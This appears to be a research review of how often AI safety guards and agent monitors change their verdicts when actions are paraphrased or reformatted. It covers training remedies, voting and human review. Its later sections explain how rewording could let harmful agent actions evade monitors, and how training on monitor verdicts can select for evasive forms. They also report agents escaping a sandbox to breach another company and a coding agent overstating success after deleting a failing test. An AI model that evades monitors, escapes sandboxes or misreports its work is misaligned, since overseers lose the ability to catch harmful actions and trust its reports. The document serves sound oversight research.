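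The rule follows the majority with a slight lean towards caution. If the guard recognised a hostile reply in only one or two of its wordings, the rule would do harm by moving the target towards "safe". With this target, accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards, including from 72.5% to 74.5% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 80.8% to 82.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

#### How much the flips fell

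Pinneri and Louizos report that after training, the average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian. These post-training figures don't match the paper's separate results for confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe replies, which average 27.8% for Llama Guard and 5.3% for Granite Guardian.

The average is a poor measure of improvement because it can fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting overconfident scores, divides the log-odds by a constant $T$ (unrelated to the temperature that controls a model's random word choice). With $T = 5$, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.64. No score crosses 0.5, so every verdict stays the same, but many replies move from the confident groups to the ambiguous one. This alone cut the larger Llama Guard's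 average from 44.5% to 20.3%, a bigger drop than the training produced.

Pinneri and Louizos also report flips separately for replies the guard rated unsafe and replies it rated safe, using a threshold of 0.5. Temperature scaling can't affect these figures. As before, a reply counts as flipped if any paraphrase changed the verdict.

| Guard | Published average | Flips among replies rated unsafe | Flips among replies rated safe |
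|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

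Verdict flips became less common among replies rated unsafe, but for the 8B guards the drop was much smaller than the published averages suggest. For five of the six guards, flips became more common among replies rated safe, which made up about 99% of the replies for the untrained Llama Guard 3 8B.

Both Llama Guards seem to have flipped more verdicts in total after training. The larger one flipped about 1.2% of its verdicts before training and at least 1.6% afterwards, since its overall rate must lie between the rates for its two groups, 1.6% and 50%. By the same reasoning, the smaller one's rate was 2.8% before and at least 2.9% after.

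A likely explanation is that the trained guards became stricter and gave more replies scores near the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a reply that tells women to avoid computer science scored 0.94 before training and 0.44 after. The new verdict is better, but a verdict based on a score of 0.44 is much easier to flip. Training probably made the Llama Guards more accurate but less consistent overall. It also changed which replies they flagged, so the lower flip rate in that group doesn't necessarily mean the same replies became more stable.

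#### Unseen styles and lost distinctions

Pinneri and Louizos say that the improvement carries over to styles the guards hadn't met in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Their results for six guards and three groups of replies give 18 comparisons, and the flip rate fell in 14. All six guards improved on replies they had confidently rated unsafe. But three of the four increases were among replies rated confidently safe:

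| Guard | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Confidently safe | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Confidently safe | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | Confidently safe | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | Ambiguous | 68.9% | 72.0% |

If most replies in this test were also in the safe group, these three guards changed their verdicts more often under unfamiliar styles after training than before. The claim that the training generalises holds for flagged replies but not for consistency in general.

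Training on faulty paraphrases can also teach a guard to ignore differences that matter. Before training, the larger Llama Guard flagged "Don't let anyone in" but cleared "Prevent any unauthorized access". After training, it scored them 0.12 and 0.44 and flagged both, although the second is ordinary security advice in most settings. Pinneri and Louizos didn't run a directional test, which would show how often this happens by using small edits that should change the verdict.

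### Training on several records of the same case

Labels prevent the collapse that averaging can cause, because a guard that calls everything safe then gets the harmful examples wrong. Pham and colleagues used labels in *UniGuard*, which trains a small guard on safety cases that each appear in several formats. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

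The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong labels. The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}$ acts on the guard's internal representation of each input, a list of numbers $z_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

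Here $P(i)$ contains the other versions of the same case with the same label, $A(i)$ contains everything in the batch that the guard compares with version $i$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of inputs for which $P(i)$ is not empty. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar inputs. The loss is small when versions of a case with the same label have similar representations and everything else is further away. If a case has both a safe and an unsafe agent run, the loss pushes their representations apart.

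The calibration loss compares the guard's confidence in its verdict, $c_i$, with a reliability score, $r_i$. This score is the average probability that the guard gives the correct label on the other versions of the case. If $g = c_i - r_i$ is the gap between the two, the loss for each input, with the settings that Pham and colleagues chose, is

$$\begin{cases} 0.2\,(g - 0.05)^2 & \text{if } g > 0.05 \\ 0.1\,(g + 0.05)^2 & \text{if } g < -0.05 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

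The penalty is therefore twice as large for overconfidence as for underconfidence, and it is zero for a gap of up to 0.05. If the guard is 95% confident about an agent run but gives the correct label only 60% probability on the other versions, the penalty is $0.2 \times 0.30^2 = 0.018$. If it is 60% confident about the run and gives the correct label 95% probability on the other versions, the penalty is 0.009.

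#### What the 45-point gain measures

*UniGuard* raised the guard's F1 score by an average of 45.12 points on three benchmarks whose format or rules differed from its training data.

| Version of the guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (the smallest Qwen3Guard) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
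| Classification and contrastive losses | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| All three losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

About 32 of the 45 points came from ordinary training on labelled examples in the new formats. The original guard had caught almost nothing on two of the benchmarks, so nearly any relevant training would have produced a large gain. The contrastive loss added about 13 points when Pham and colleagues left out the calibration loss. A simpler loss that rewarded consistent predictions did about as well in the full system, so the benefit seems to come from linking versions of the same case rather than from the particular formula. The calibration loss hardly affected F1, but the guard's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely without it.

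F1 is also a weak measure of how well the guard separates safe from unsafe runs. About half the runs in ATBench are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every run would score about 66, roughly what *UniGuard* scored. The guard's F1 rises to 75 on the runs where it is most confident, so it isn't flagging every run with equal confidence. Its false positive rate would still be more informative than F1.

These results show that training on some formats helped on benchmarks with other formats, but those benchmarks contain different cases, so none of the results measure flips. Pham and colleagues did test whether the guard represented versions of the same case similarly, and the closest match to an input was another version of that case 43% of the time, up from 3%. Similar representations make similar verdicts more likely but don't guarantee them. Their 100 held-out cases already exist in several versions,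 so flips would be easy to count, although some would reflect differences in the evidence.

#### Safe and unsafe actions in the same context

StepGuard, the one agent guard that stayed stable in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, was trained on pairs with the same context but different actions. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to write groups of four runs. In a group about travel, an agent might read a review page containing a planted instruction to send the traveller's passport details to a stranger.

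| Run | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | Sends the details |
| Refusal | Declines and explains why |
| Safe alternative | Recognises the risk and completes the booking another way |
| Ordinary use | Uses the same tools in a separate task with no attack |

The first three runs are identical up to the decisive step, so the guard can't distinguish them by context alone. The fourth run stops the guard from treating the tools themselves as a sign of danger. Adding such runs raised F1 on the AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2. Quality checks removed most of the generated material, leaving only 1,630 of 5,250 groups in one batch.

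Zheng and colleagues then trained the guard using reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, it was judging less accurately. The accuracy gap between safe and unsafe actions was 8 points, compared with 13 after the same training without the extra weighting.

StepGuard's training data may help explain why shell commands didn't disrupt it. For 15 sensitive tools, Zheng and colleagues matched each unsafe use with an authorised use of the same tool. One of those tools ran shell commands, so StepGuard learned from examples in which a shell command was acceptable. If the other guards flagged harmless bookings because they associated shells with danger, this training would have corrected the problem directly. Nobody has tested this by retraining StepGuard without those pairs. The training also didn't completely remove the association between sensitive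 tools and danger, since harmless uses of such tools still made up 44% of the false positives that Zheng and colleagues examined.

### Combining verdicts on several versions

An operator who can't retrain a monitor can run it on several versions of the same action and combine the verdicts. The benefit depends on whether the monitor makes different mistakes on different versions. If each of three verdicts has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority is wrong is

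$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%. If the monitor makes the same mistakes on every version, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Intermediate cases can be close to the bad end. Suppose the monitor misjudges 8% of actions in every version and makes independent mistakes on the rest, for an error rate of 10% overall. A majority of three would then be wrong 8.1% of the time.

The operator can also flag an action if any version is flagged, or only if all are. For a monitor with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate, independent errors would give these results:

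| Rule for three versions | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One version only | 5% | 85% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Any version flagged | 14.3% | 99.7% |
| All versions flagged | 0.01% | 61.4% |

If the errors were identical, every row would match the first. The figures that assume independent errors are too optimistic for most monitors. When Zhou and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same text, most of the errors recurred, and a monitor that misunderstands an action will often misunderstand it when it is worded differently.

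The table shows how several rules perform when the monitor's errors are real. It applies them to TS-Guard's verdicts on the JSON and shell versions of the AgentDojo steps in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, using counts reconstructed from the published rates.

| Rule | Harmless steps blocked (of 868) | Harmful steps missed (of 352) |
|---|---|---|
| Shell version only | 252 | 18 |
| JSON version only | 68 | 41 |
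| Block if either is flagged | 264 | 15 |
| Block only if both are flagged | 56 | 44 |

Combining the two verdicts gains very little. Blocking a step when either version is flagged gives almost the same results as using the shell version alone, and blocking only when both are flagged gives almost the same results as using JSON alone. This is because TS-Guard flagged nearly everything in the shell version that it had flagged in JSON, along with many more harmless steps. An operator would do about as well by converting everything to whichever format gives the balance of errors they prefer.

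Extra readings also take time and money. StepGuard took 0.6 seconds to check a tool call, or about 7% of the time an agent spent on an AgentDojo task. Three readings would take three times as much compute, but they could run at the same time.

Voting doesn't guarantee consistency either. If the operator's paraphraser writes three versions of one email and then three versions of an equivalent email, the two sets will differ, so the majority verdicts may differ too. Voting over a fixed set of formats avoids this, but only if a program can convert each action into every format. In that case, the operator could convert every action into a single format instead.

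### Sending disagreements to a person

An operator can also treat disagreement between versions as a sign of doubt and pass the action to a person. Nobody appears to have tested this with agent monitors, but Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tried it in hate-speech moderation. A small classifier scored two versions of each of 3,017 texts originally generated by language models, one in English and one in a mixture of Tamil and English. The system used the score to allow a text, flag it or send it for review. The outcome differed between the two versions for 26.5% of the texts.

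The table shows three ways of handling the mixed-language texts. Under the confidence rule, a text went to review whenever the classifier's confidence in its label was below 96.5%.

| Rule | Hateful texts allowed | Harmless texts flagged | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Review if confidence is low | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Review if the versions disagree | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

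Using disagreement as a signal reduced both kinds of error and required less review than the confidence rule, although the confidence rule flagged fewer harmless texts. Review rose by only 5.8 points because most of the texts with different outcomes were already going to review in their mixed-language form.

The rule had an advantage it would lack in practice, because the classifier also received the English original. A real system would have to translate the text, and Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues didn't measure the cost of translation or the errors it would introduce. A system with a good English version could also judge that version alone. Judging only the English original sent just 13.8% of texts for review, but it allowed 4.0% of hateful texts and flagged 6.9% of harmless ones.

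Sending a person every step where TS-Guard gave different verdicts on the JSON and shell versions would mean reviewing 237 of 1,220 steps (19%). The monitor would handle the rest alone, wrongly blocking 56 harmless steps and missing 15 harmful ones. If the reviewers made no mistakes, those would be the only errors, compared with 68 harmless steps blocked and 41 harmful ones missed using JSON alone. But if the reviewers stopped only 13.6% of the 29 harmful steps sent to them, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command, about 40 harmful steps would get through in total, almost as many as with JSON alone. Reviewers might be more careful if they knew that the monitor had given conflicting verdicts.

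Disagreement between verdicts can't reveal errors that a monitor makes in every version. Qwen 3.8 27B wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless AgentDojo steps, and its verdicts hardly ever changed with format, so a rule that sends steps to a person when verdicts disagree would miss almost all of those errors. The rule is most useful for unstable monitors, but they also give people the most steps to review.

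Another approach is to let the monitor defer when it can't reach a verdict. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) gave a monitor that option when it checked agents' steps before they ran. On retail tasks, with eight steps checked at a time, blocking every sequence on which the monitor deferred would have stopped 61% of the sound sequences but only 38% of the faulty ones. If people reviewed the deferred sequences, they would therefore spend most of their time on sound ones unless faulty sequences were very common.

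## What flip rates say about how easily a monitor could be evaded

A flip rate averages over rewrites that an experimenter chose and counts verdict changes in both directions. Evasion depends more narrowly on how often a harmful action that the monitor would have caught gets through in another form. One monitor can therefore have a higher flip rate than another and still be harder to evade.

### Only flips from unsafe to safe help an agent escape notice

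GovAI's report *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes reviews in which people examine the runs a monitor has flagged. If a rewrite flips the monitor's verdict on a harmful action from unsafe to safe, the reviewers never see that action, whereas a flip from safe to unsafe gives them one more run to examine.

When Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote JSON tool calls as shell commands, TS-Guard changed 237 of its AgentDojo verdicts. Only three of those changes let through a harmful step that it had caught in JSON, or about 1% of the harmful steps it had caught. For an operator worried about evasion, this 1% matters more than the overall flip rate of 19%.

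Extra blocking can still cause misses later, because it gives operators a reason to loosen the monitor. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the data company Snowflake reports reviewing 610 sessions that its agent monitor had flagged. Of these, 561 were authorised engineering and security work and 21 were confirmed detections. Staff who see that ratio every week may well raise the score a session needs to be flagged.

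TS-Guard's results give a rough idea of how many more harmful steps a guard could miss if an operator loosened it to reduce false positives. If the operator brought its false positive rate with shell commands back from 29% to the original 8%, a $d'$ of 2.2 implies that recall would fall from 95% to about 78%. The guard would then miss about 77 of the 352 harmful steps, compared with 18 before the loosening and 41 in JSON. TS-Guard's labels can't be adjusted this finely, but the example shows how flips that look safe can lead to more misses once an operator loosens the guard in response.

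### The same average can hide very different risks

Suppose a monitor catches 1,000 harmful outputs in their original form. An experimenter writes 50 versions of each, and the monitor misses 2% of these 50,000. Many different monitors would give that result.

| How the flips are spread | Average flip rate | Outputs with at least one version that passes | Outputs (of 1,000) that flip in both of two versions |
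|---|---|---|---|
| One output in 50 always flips, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 20 |
| One output in 10 flips 20% of the time, the rest never do | 2% | 10% | 4 |
| Every output flips 2% of the time | 2% | 64% | 0.4 |
| Every output flips in exactly one of its 50 versions | 2% | 100% | 0 |

In the first three rows, each version of an output flips independently with a probability $p_i$ that belongs to that output. With $n$ versions of each of $N$ outputs, the expected share with at least one miss is

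$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^n$$

If every $p_i$ is 0.02, this is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. If one output in 50 has a $p_i$ of 1 and the rest have a $p_i$ of 0, it is 2%. The last row is even higher because its flips aren't independent.

In every row, an agent that writes a harmful action once, without knowing how the monitor will react, has on average a 2% chance of getting through. An agent that submitted one version after another would usually be flagged repeatedly. In the third row, the monitor would flag an average of 49 versions before it passed one, and an operator ought to notice that. The difference between the rows matters most when some process selects the versions that pass.

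The remedy also depends on how the flips are spread across actions. In the first row, the monitor misjudges a fixed set of actions whenever they are reworded, so the operator can look for what those actions have in common. In the third row, no action stands out, so the operator has no such set to examine.

How easily a monitor could be evaded also depends on whether the same version flips the verdict again on a second reading. A second reading would catch most random misses but no persistent ones, and most of the flips that Zhou and colleagues re-examined were persistent.

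Studies should therefore report how flips are spread over outputs and whether they recur, as well as the average flip rate. Two versions of each output, rather than 50, are enough to separate the first row from the third, as the last column shows. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran each monitor once on each version, so their experiment can't show which flips persist. But they released their results for every step, so other researchers could count how many steps flipped in both the Python and the shell version.

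### What a test with no flips shows

If a monitor's true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 trials and a flip rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. So 300 trials without a flip rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but they don't show that the rate is zero. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$.

Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its 1,220 AgentDojo verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the calls as Python or shell commands. But only the roughly 345 harmful steps it originally caught could become misses, so its true rate of new misses could still be as high as about 0.9% for each format. Claude Sonnet 5 had one new miss among roughly 348 such steps, so its true rate could be as high as about 1.4%.

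Both limits assume that the steps are independent, but many came from the same runs. If the steps had come from only 100 runs, and all the steps in a run flipped together, the limit for Gemini would be about 3%.

Even if the flip rate is known to be at most 1%, many outputs could still evade the monitor. If each version of an output had an independent 1% chance of flipping the verdict, 40% of outputs would have at least one passing version among 50. Under the same assumption, showing that this share is below 5% would take about 2,900 trials without a flip.

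The limit also applies only to the kinds of change and output tested. Gemini's verdicts, for example, didn't flip in the format tests, but some did in Bounite and Iklassov's experiment on the order of evidence, though that experiment also gave it a different task.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives broader evidence that good results on one set of outputs may not hold on another. It tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on responses that four language models gave when researchers tried to elicit harmful content. Earlier studies had found that such judges agreed closely with people. On a sample of these less familiar responses, half of them harmful, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. A different threshold for calling a response harmful wouldn't have helped much. On one model's responses, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge,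 ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

The judges were older models, and the sample was unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the judges would have done better on an unfiltered stream of responses. The result still shows that an operator can't assume a monitor's error rates will stay the same when the outputs change.

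### When the monitor's verdict decides which outputs survive

In that filtering, the first judge marked 6,642 responses as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. The original pool contained so many harmless responses that even occasional mistakes outnumbered the responses the judge correctly marked as harmful. If someone instead selects the outputs that a monitor passes, any harmful actions among them are ones the monitor missed.

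Training can make the forms that a monitor misses more common. Suppose a model writes harmful actions in two forms. The rare form makes up 2% of them, and the monitor misses 20% of the actions in that form but only 5% of those in the common form. The developer then trains the next model to imitate only the outputs that pass. If each new model uses the two forms in the same proportion as the harmful actions that passed, the ratio of rare to common quadruples every round.

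| Rounds of selection | Harmful actions in the rare form | Harmful actions the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 8% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 57% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 84% | 17.6% |

Neither the developer nor the model has to intend this. Because the monitor hasn't changed, a consistency test on the original outputs would give the same flip rate after the fourth round as before the first. Khullar and colleagues found that tests on saved examples also understated the bias of models that monitor their own work. An operator would need to repeat the consistency test on outputs from the newly trained model.

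Selection also makes harmful actions a smaller share of what the model does, as the developer wanted, because harmless actions pass the monitor much more often. The monitor then flags less both because fewer of the actions are harmful and because more of the harmful ones take forms that it misses. The number of flags can't separate these two effects, but rewriting a sample of the new outputs in a different form would help. If the monitor flags many more of them after rewriting, and people confirm that those actions are harmful, the model has probably drifted towards forms that the monitor misses.

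The strength of this effect depends on how directly the verdicts influence training. Rewarding a model each time its output passes would put strong pressure on it to pass. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a looser link, in which staff track monitor flags during training and use them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A few such decisions create far less selection pressure than thousands of automatic rewards, but a developer who kept changing a run until the flags stopped would still be selecting for a model that the monitor doesn't flag.

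Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a monitor for reward hacking, meaning cheating to score well in training, and says it doesn't train its models against that monitor. This removes the most direct way training could select for outputs that evade the monitor, but it also means the monitor's verdicts aren't used to train the cheating away.

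### Strong monitors, false claims and other safeguards

In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, flips caused by format were mostly a problem of weak monitors. The frontier models barely reacted to format, so an operator who uses one of them has little reason to fear that a harmful call will get through because the agent wrote it as a shell command. But nobody in that experiment searched for versions of a harmful call that would pass.

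Developers also don't always use their strongest models as monitors, because a monitor has to read a lot of text at low cost. Diario TI reports that the monitors Anthropic used for its internal agents in mid-2026 were weaker models than the agents. These monitors may be as stable as Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic would have to test them to know.

A second objection is that consistency does not protect against lies. A monitor that accepts an agent's false report will probably accept it in any wording, and its flip rate will be zero. False reports are common enough to matter. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them, or roughly 170. In one example of overselling, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

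This objection is correct, so a low flip rate doesn't show that a monitor checks claims. To test for that, an evaluator would keep the agent's report the same and change the facts, for example by comparing a run in which the agent converted every software test with one in which it deleted a test. The monitor should flag only the second run. Consistency still matters for a monitor that does check claims, because it should check them however the agent phrases them.

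The third objection is that no developer relies on a single monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a combination of alignment training, sandboxes (restricted environments for running agents), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. A sandbox that blocks internet access does so whatever the agent writes, so an agent that evades the monitor may still be unable to do much harm.

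A second monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tended to fail together. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. Safeguards that use different evidence are more likely to fail separately. For some sensitive work, OpenAI compares an agent's transcript with network logs, according to Diario TI. Rewording a message doesn't change which computers the agent contacted.

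If monitors are arranged so that each one examines only what the previous one flagged, a harmful action must be flagged at every stage to be caught. Adding a stage reduces false alarms, but it can't recover what earlier stages missed and may miss some of what they flagged. Three such stages that each caught 95% of the harmful actions reaching them would together catch 86%.

OpenAI's monitoring system partly avoids this problem. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first stage uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and a random 5% of what they pass is reviewed further anyway. The most advanced training runs and internal use of Codex skip this stage and go straight to a model that reviews the transcript.

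Random checks work best against persistent errors. If the first stage missed the same kind of action 50 times, a 5% sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 5% for a single isolated miss. The reviewer might still fail to recognise a sampled action as harmful if it shared the first stage's weakness.

### What developers test and what evaluators ask for

No AI developer appears to have published a paraphrase or format test of its own monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists other kinds of test: recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal activity, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the tests include attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors.

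In one of the recorded incidents, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recording through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face, so they would have caught the incident as it was recorded. OpenAI could use the same recording and software to test whether the alert depended on the wording, by rewording the agents' messages and replaying the recording several times.

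Anthropic's published Siren evaluation varies the situation, giving agents routine tasks in more than 1,700 scenarios where the sandbox is deliberately weakened and something useful is left outside it. Anthropic also used Siren to calibrate the monitor in Claude Code, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Varied scenarios help set a threshold, but they don't show whether the monitor gives two versions of the same action the same verdict.

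OpenAI says it also uses agents as auditors, which change a task, observe how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. Their main aim is to find misbehaviour, but the cases they find can also be used to test whether safeguards would detect it. An adaptive search comes closer to measuring a worst case than any average over fixed rewrites. But if the search finds nothing, that shows only that this auditor failed with the computing power it had.

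Outside evaluators have begun to set out what a developer should be able to demonstrate. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and try to verify or refute specific safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims about detection, including these:

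- **Coverage:** monitors run everywhere that the company uses agents internally.
- **Capability:** if a "rogue internal deployment" occurred, roughly meaning that agents were running inside the company outside its control, the monitors would detect it.
- **Trust:** the monitors themselves are trusted.

A consistency test mainly provides evidence about capability. A developer that cites high recall on recorded incidents assumes that recall would be about the same if an agent had expressed itself differently, and the test checks that assumption. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) adds the claim that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. Selection based on a monitor's verdicts could undermine that claim even if the monitor had a low flip rate.

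Coverage may matter more than consistency for some systems. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex activity that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026, according to Diario TI. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found. If a monitor reads 90% of harmful actions and catches 95% of those it reads, it catches 85.5% overall. Reading all of them would raise the total to 95%, while removing flips so that it catches 97% of those it reads would raise the total to 87.3%.

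Evaluators may soon be able to run consistency tests on monitors in use. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can get access to OpenAI's monitoring systems where an evaluation needs it. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers.
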